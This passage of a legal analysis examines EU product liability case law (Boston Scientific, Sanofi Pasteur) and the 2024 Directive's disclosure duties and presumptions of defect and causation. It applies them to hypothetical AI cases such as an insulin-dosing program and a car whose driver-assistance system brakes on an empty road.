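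The omission of the word "group" could matter more. The two patients insured by AOK had different models, a Pulsar 470 and a Meridian 976, and Guidant's warning covered both. If each model is its own production series, proof of a defect in one does not directly help a patient who has the other.

However, no article of the European Union's 2024 Directive contains the rule about production series. A claimant can therefore argue that Article 7 keeps the definition that the Court interpreted in 2015, and that a recital cannot narrow that interpretation. A manufacturer can reply that the legislature knew about the ruling and chose narrower words. The claimant's argument is better, because recital 30 describes one situation in which a court may dispense with individual proof but does not rule out others.

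### Recalls and updates as evidence

Article 7(2)(g) of the 2024 Directive requires courts to consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or a company. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, referred to interventions without naming recalls. Under recital 34, an intervention does not in itself create a presumption that the product is defective, so a company that recalls a product as a precaution can still argue that the product was safe.

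The content of a recall notice may matter more than the recall itself. In its letters, Guidant identified the part, explained how it could fail and gave figures. A notice that only asked customers to return a product "for safety reasons" would have helped the insurers much less.

Article 7(3) and recital 35 extend to updates the old rule that a better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective. Otherwise a developer would create evidence against itself whenever it improved its software. But if the release notes say that the new version corrects a dangerous error, the claimant can rely on that error. Under Article 11(2), if a product is defective because it lacks an update that was needed for safety and within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

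### A dangerous error in insulin software

Neither *Boston Scientific* nor recital 30 deals with software, so how they would apply to it has to be inferred. Suppose version 4 of an AI program that sets insulin doses runs on 20,000 pumps, and the manufacturer confirms that the program set a dangerous overdose on three of them. Another user collapses from low blood sugar, and the records on that user's pump are lost.

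A software version seems to be a production series, and a more uniform one than a batch of pacemakers. If a mistake in the code caused the overdoses, every copy contains it, so the user hardly needs *Boston Scientific*. The ruling is useful when nobody can find the cause, as may happen with a neural network. The manufacturer might then argue that the overdoses came from the software's interaction with one type of sensor, and that only pumps with that sensor belong to the series.

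A device's error rate is better measured per user than per dose, because the legal test is how safe the product is for a person. A pump that sets a dose every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year. Across 20,000 pumps, even an error in one dose out of 100 million would mean about 21 dangerous doses a year, or one for every 950 users.

Even if the court classifies every copy as defective, the user must still show that the defect caused the collapse, perhaps with the help of a presumption under Article 10. The insurers in *Boston Scientific* could show causation more easily, because the risk itself was the reason for the operations.

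Copies that each learn from their own user are no longer identical, but that need not defeat the claim, because the pacemakers' seals did not all decay at the same rate either. The source of the error matters more. If the original program or its method of learning was at fault, all the copies share the danger, and under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. If one pump learned a bad rule from a broken sensor, its error is much weaker evidence that the other pumps are defective.

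The recoverable costs depend on what it takes to make the pump safe. The user who collapsed can claim for that injury even if an update fixes the fault the next day. A user who was not hurt is in the same position as the defibrillator patient. If a free update is enough, the cost of surgery to replace an implanted pump is not recoverable. That cost might be recoverable if the update only turned off automatic dosing and left the patient without protection at night.

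Most insulin pumps, however, are worn outside the body, so replacing one involves no operation that could count as a personal injury. The price of a new pump is probably not recoverable either, because the Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. It is less certain who pays if a patient spends two nights under observation in hospital while waiting for the update. The Court said that compensation covers everything needed to restore safety, which would support a claim for the hospital stay, but Bergkamp points out that it said this in its reasoning and not in its formal answer.

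## Sanofi Pasteur: proving defect and cause by circumstantial evidence

The main dispute in *Boston Scientific* was about the defect, but in *Sanofi Pasteur* causation was at least as hard to prove as the defect. A man had fallen ill after a vaccination, and medical research had not established why.

### One illness, four French judgments

Between December 1998 and July 1999 a Frenchman, whom the judgment calls Mr W, received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur. His first symptoms appeared in August 1999, and in November 2000 doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. He came to need constant care and died in 2011. He, his wife and their two daughters had sued the company in 2006.

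The family had no study showing that the vaccine causes multiple sclerosis. Their evidence was that Mr W's symptoms began soon after the injections and that neither he nor his relatives had a history of the disease. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, allowed judges to treat such facts as "serious, specific and consistent" evidence of a defect and a causal link, even where medical research had not established that link.

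The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017) recounts how French judges disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough. A court in Nanterre found for the family in 2009. The appeal court in Versailles accepted the causal link but not the defect, because it thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in general. The Cour de cassation set that judgment aside because the Versailles court had not considered whether the facts suggesting causation also suggested a defect.

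The case then went to the appeal court in Paris, which also rejected causation. It noted that health authorities in France and abroad had all dismissed a link, that the disease probably begins months or years before the first symptoms, and that 92% to 95% of patients have no family history of it. When the family appealed again, the Cour de cassation asked the Court of Justice whether its own approach to evidence was compatible with Article 4 of the 1985 Directive.

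### What a court may infer

The Court of Justice ruled on 21 June 2017 that national courts could accept circumstantial evidence as proof of defect and cause. Article 4 determines who bears the burden of proof, but leaves the means and standard of proof to national law, as long as national rules do not make a claim practically impossible or excessively difficult.

The French approach did not reverse the burden of proof, because the victim still had to prove each fact the judge relied on. The Court also held that a country would breach the Directive if it accepted only proof from medical research, because nobody could then win a claim on which research had reached no conclusion.

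According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), the evidence must support the conclusion with "a sufficiently high degree of probability". After considering the producer's evidence, the judge must also find that a defect is the most plausible explanation for the damage. The Court thought three facts together might be enough: the timing, the absence of a personal and family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases after vaccination.

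The same facts can prove the defect. A judge who concludes that the vaccine caused the disease may also conclude that the vaccine lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, because it did abnormal and particularly serious harm to a patient.

The second holding limits the first. The Cour de cassation had asked whether a causal link could *always* count as established once certain facts were present. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected such a fixed list, although it would have made French judgments more consistent. Judges must remain free to assess the evidence until they have heard both sides. The Court added in paragraph 54 that even a presumption the producer could rebut would breach Article 4 if it applied automatically, because the producer might have to disprove causation before the judge had looked at the producer's evidence.

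### Where the Court and its Advocate General parted

In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2017), Michal Bobek agreed that courts could rely on circumstantial evidence. He distinguished the scientific question of whether a substance can cause a disease in general from the legal question of whether it harmed the claimant. He thought that requiring research on the general question would add a new defence to the list in Article 7 of the 1985 Directive, but that a court would be just as wrong to ignore the available research.

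Bobek was more cautious than the Court about the evidence. He said that some facts, such as the manufacturer's turnover, could never support an inference of defect, but he declined to say whether the timing of Mr W's symptoms could, because he thought French judges should decide that. He was more permissive about presumptions. He reasoned that a rebuttable presumption laid down by law will sometimes produce the wrong result, but that it is meant to make the administration of justice efficient, and the producer can still present evidence against it.

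Sanofi Pasteur had also argued that a product is defective only if its harms outweigh its benefits to society. Bobek rejected this condition because the Directive does not contain it. His view is easier to accept for compensation than for safety regulation. A vaccine can be well worth licensing even if it seriously injures one patient in a million, and the manufacturer can spread the cost of compensating that patient over all the doses it sells. However, his view leaves fairly little content in the definition of a defect, because proving that a product caused a serious injury then comes close to proving that it was defective.

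### Did the Court ignore the science?

The Court required proof, but accepted that it could come from evidence other than medical research. The headline of Cheng's (2017) news report, "EU court: Vaccines can be blamed for illnesses without proof", is therefore wrong.

Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper (2017), in *C-621/15*, criticise the ruling more carefully. They object to the Court's statement that research "neither confirms nor rules out" a link, since most studies, some with several thousand participants, had found none. They also think the Court gave too much weight to individual cases, and worry that the ruling will increase distrust of vaccines. In a 2016 survey, 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with an average of 13% worldwide.

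The objection to the wording is fair. The Cour de cassation had asked only about a disease for which research "does not establish" a link, and the Court's version makes the evidence sound more evenly balanced than the Paris court had found it. But Smillie and colleagues go too far when they write that the Court approved relief for the family. The Court said that a national court might find the vaccine to be the most plausible explanation for Mr W's illness, but it did not make that finding itself and granted no relief.

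A better reason to worry about the ruling is that the three facts it mentions are weak evidence of what causes multiple sclerosis. If at least 92% of all patients have no family history, most patients would lack one whatever the cause. Even if every case caused by a vaccine lacked a family history, its absence would raise the odds that the vaccine was responsible by a factor of only about 1.09 (1 divided by 0.92). Reported cases are also hard to interpret, because France had run a mass vaccination campaign and some of the people vaccinated would have developed the disease anyway. The number of reports is weak evidence unless it is higher than the number expected by chance.

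"Most plausible explanation" is also a risky test on its own. If a judge gives the vaccine a 30% chance of being the cause and seven other explanations 10% each, the vaccine is the most plausible explanation but probably not the cause. The requirement of a sufficiently high degree of probability should prevent a claimant from winning on such figures, but national courts decide how high is sufficient.

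The family ultimately lost when the Cour de cassation dismissed their appeal on 18 October 2017, leaving the Paris judgment in place. The French courts were allowed to draw the inference but did not have to if they found the evidence too weak.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the 2024 Directive

A claimant who depends on a judge's willingness to infer defect and cause cannot easily predict the result. The EU's 2024 Directive keeps the burden of proof on the claimant, but Articles 9 and 10 add a right to evidence and several presumptions that a court must apply when their conditions are met.

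Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The court can also require the defendant to present evidence, such as a few million lines of sensor data, in an easily understandable form. Defendants have a similar right to evidence held by the claimant.

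Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Under the same recital, a product also counts as breaching safety requirements if it lacks a legally required means of recording its own operation. A manufacturer therefore cannot improve its position by leaving it out.

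Under Article 10(3), once it is established that a product is defective, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under recital 47, courts judge this mainly by looking at similar cases. The presumption will therefore help the victim of a familiar kind of accident more than the first person to suffer a new kind.

Article 10(4) will probably matter most for AI. It applies where, despite disclosure, the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the disputed point is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant must give reasons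 why proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain the system's characteristics.

The Directive does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, so it must mean something less. The recital also refers to *a* likely cause, which is easier to show than *the* likely cause because an accident can have several likely causes. Courts in different countries may well read the word differently, and the old disagreement among French judges could return.

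Under Article 10(5), the defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Even so, the Court's reasoning in paragraph 54 would probably have prevented a member state from introducing some of them under the 1985 Directive. The EU legislature could adopt them because it was free to replace the law that the Court was interpreting. But if a country applied the new presumptions to a car placed on the market in 2025, the manufacturer could object that they breach Article 4 of the 1985 Directive.

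The new rules would not necessarily have helped Mr W's family. Recital 48 gives the link between a pharmaceutical product and the onset of a health condition as an example of complexity, so the family could probably have shown excessive difficulty. But they would still have had to persuade a judge that the vaccine was a likely cause, and the Paris court's reasons for doubting that would have been just as relevant.

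### How the ruling influenced the reform

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the product liability proposal, cites *Sanofi Pasteur* as an example of the Court endorsing national efforts to ease the burden of proof. It reports that failure to prove the defect or its link with the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims, and that national courts had referred questions about the burden of proof three times in ten years.

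BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, argued from the case law that national courts already had the tools they needed, while the consumer organisation BEUC thought the rulings did not go far enough. The European Group on Tort Law, a group of legal scholars, objected that differences between courts made judgments hard to predict.

The ruling was therefore part of the Commission's case for reform, but it was not a model for Article 10 of the 2024 Directive. When describing the case, the Commission mentioned that courts may presume a causal link on sufficiently robust evidence, but left out the Court's objection to automatic presumptions. The Directive takes up the aim of the holding that allowed courts to presume causation, but departs from the holding against automatic presumptions.

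EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, complained that the proposal would in practice reverse the burden of proof. It also argued that a court should not presume a medicine defective when the responsible regulator has not found it defective. The first complaint is partly right, since a manufacturer that cannot rebut a presumption loses on that point. But the claimant has to establish something first, and a manufacturer can avoid one of the presumptions by disclosing its evidence. The second complaint is less convincing because a regulator decides whether a medicine is acceptable for patients in general, and the absence of a finding does not show that a particular patient was unharmed.

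### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The AI Liability Directive proposal used similar methods for claims based on fault. Article 3 would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system. A person who had not yet sued could also have asked for such an order if the provider or user had already refused a request. If a defendant in a claim for damages ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

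Article 4 dealt with a difficulty specific to AI. Suppose an employer feeds its recruitment software data that the instructions forbid, and the software gives an applicant a low score. The applicant may be able to prove the employer's mistake, but not that it led to the score. The court would have presumed that link if the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

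For a high-risk system, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, it would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

| | 2024 Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | AI Liability Directive proposal, Articles 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product | Someone's fault |
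| Disclosure | In any claim under the Directive | Only for high-risk AI systems |
| Effect of refusing disclosure | Court presumes a defect | Court presumes a breach of duty |
| Presumed causal link | Between the defect and the damage | Between the fault and the AI system's output |
| Right to rebut | Yes | Yes |

The proposal would have left the claimant with more to prove, because its presumption covered only the first half of the causal chain. But it would have applied more widely. According to the European Commission, national fault-based claims are open to businesses as well as individuals, and in some member states they cover discrimination and pure economic loss. *Sanofi Pasteur* is less directly relevant here, since that ruling concerned proof under no-fault law.

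Since the withdrawal, national rules of evidence determine whether a judge may infer that the employer's mistake caused the applicant's low score.

People who can claim under the product rules can also sue for fault. Article 2(4)(b) of the 2024 Directive preserves national claims on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product". Such parallel claims were at issue in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a separate case that the Court of Justice decided on 26 March 2026. The wording of Article 2(4)(b) suggests that a claimant must point to some misconduct, such as ignoring reports of accidents, and cannot just relabel the defect as fault.

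### A car that brakes for nothing

Suppose a manufacturer launches a car in 2027 with a driver-assistance system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. On a clear motorway the car brakes hard, and the driver injures her neck. Her dashcam shows an empty road. The manufacturer has the car's sensor logs but refuses to hand them over.

The dashcam recording and a medical report should make the claim plausible enough for disclosure. If the manufacturer still withholds the logs, the court must presume that the car was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption with test results, but a judge may wonder why it prefers them to a record of the event. Trade secrecy can justify restricting access to the logs, but it does not justify keeping them from the court.

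The manufacturer has a stronger defence if it never had any logs, because Article 9 covers only evidence at its disposal. But if the law required the car to keep logs, their absence breaches a safety requirement and leads to the same presumption, unless the manufacturer shows that the car was safe anyway. If the law did not require them, the driver needs another way to prove her case.

She could argue that braking on an empty road is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might reply that she pressed the pedal herself, or that a deer ran across just outside the camera's view. Her argument is weaker if the recording shows a plastic bag blowing across the lane, because some braking may then be reasonable and a malfunction is no longer obvious.

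Once the court has presumed a defect, the driver must still show that it caused the injury. For the court to presume this causal link, Article 10(3) requires an *established* defect, but it does not specify whether a presumed defect counts. A presumed defect should count, because an unrebutted presumption would otherwise be of little use. A neck injury is typical of sudden braking, so the court would presume the link. The manufacturer could rebut it with medical records showing that the driver already had the injury. If a van following too closely had also hit the car from behind, under Article 13 that would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the driver.

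Now suppose the manufacturer changes its mind and discloses everything. The logs show that the network classified something as a pedestrian, but not why. The presumption for withholding evidence no longer applies, so Article 10(4) becomes the driver's best argument. She has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps with the dashcam recording and reports of similar incidents in other cars, but she does not have to explain the network's mistake. The manufacturer could answer with radar data showing a real object in the road, or evidence that the pedal was pressed.

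The driver's position would be weaker if the car had reached the market in 2025. The judge could still infer a defect from the recording, as *Sanofi Pasteur* allows, but what followed from withholding the logs would depend on the country. The Commission found that a German court could presume the point the claimant was trying to prove, while French and Polish law provided for a penalty.
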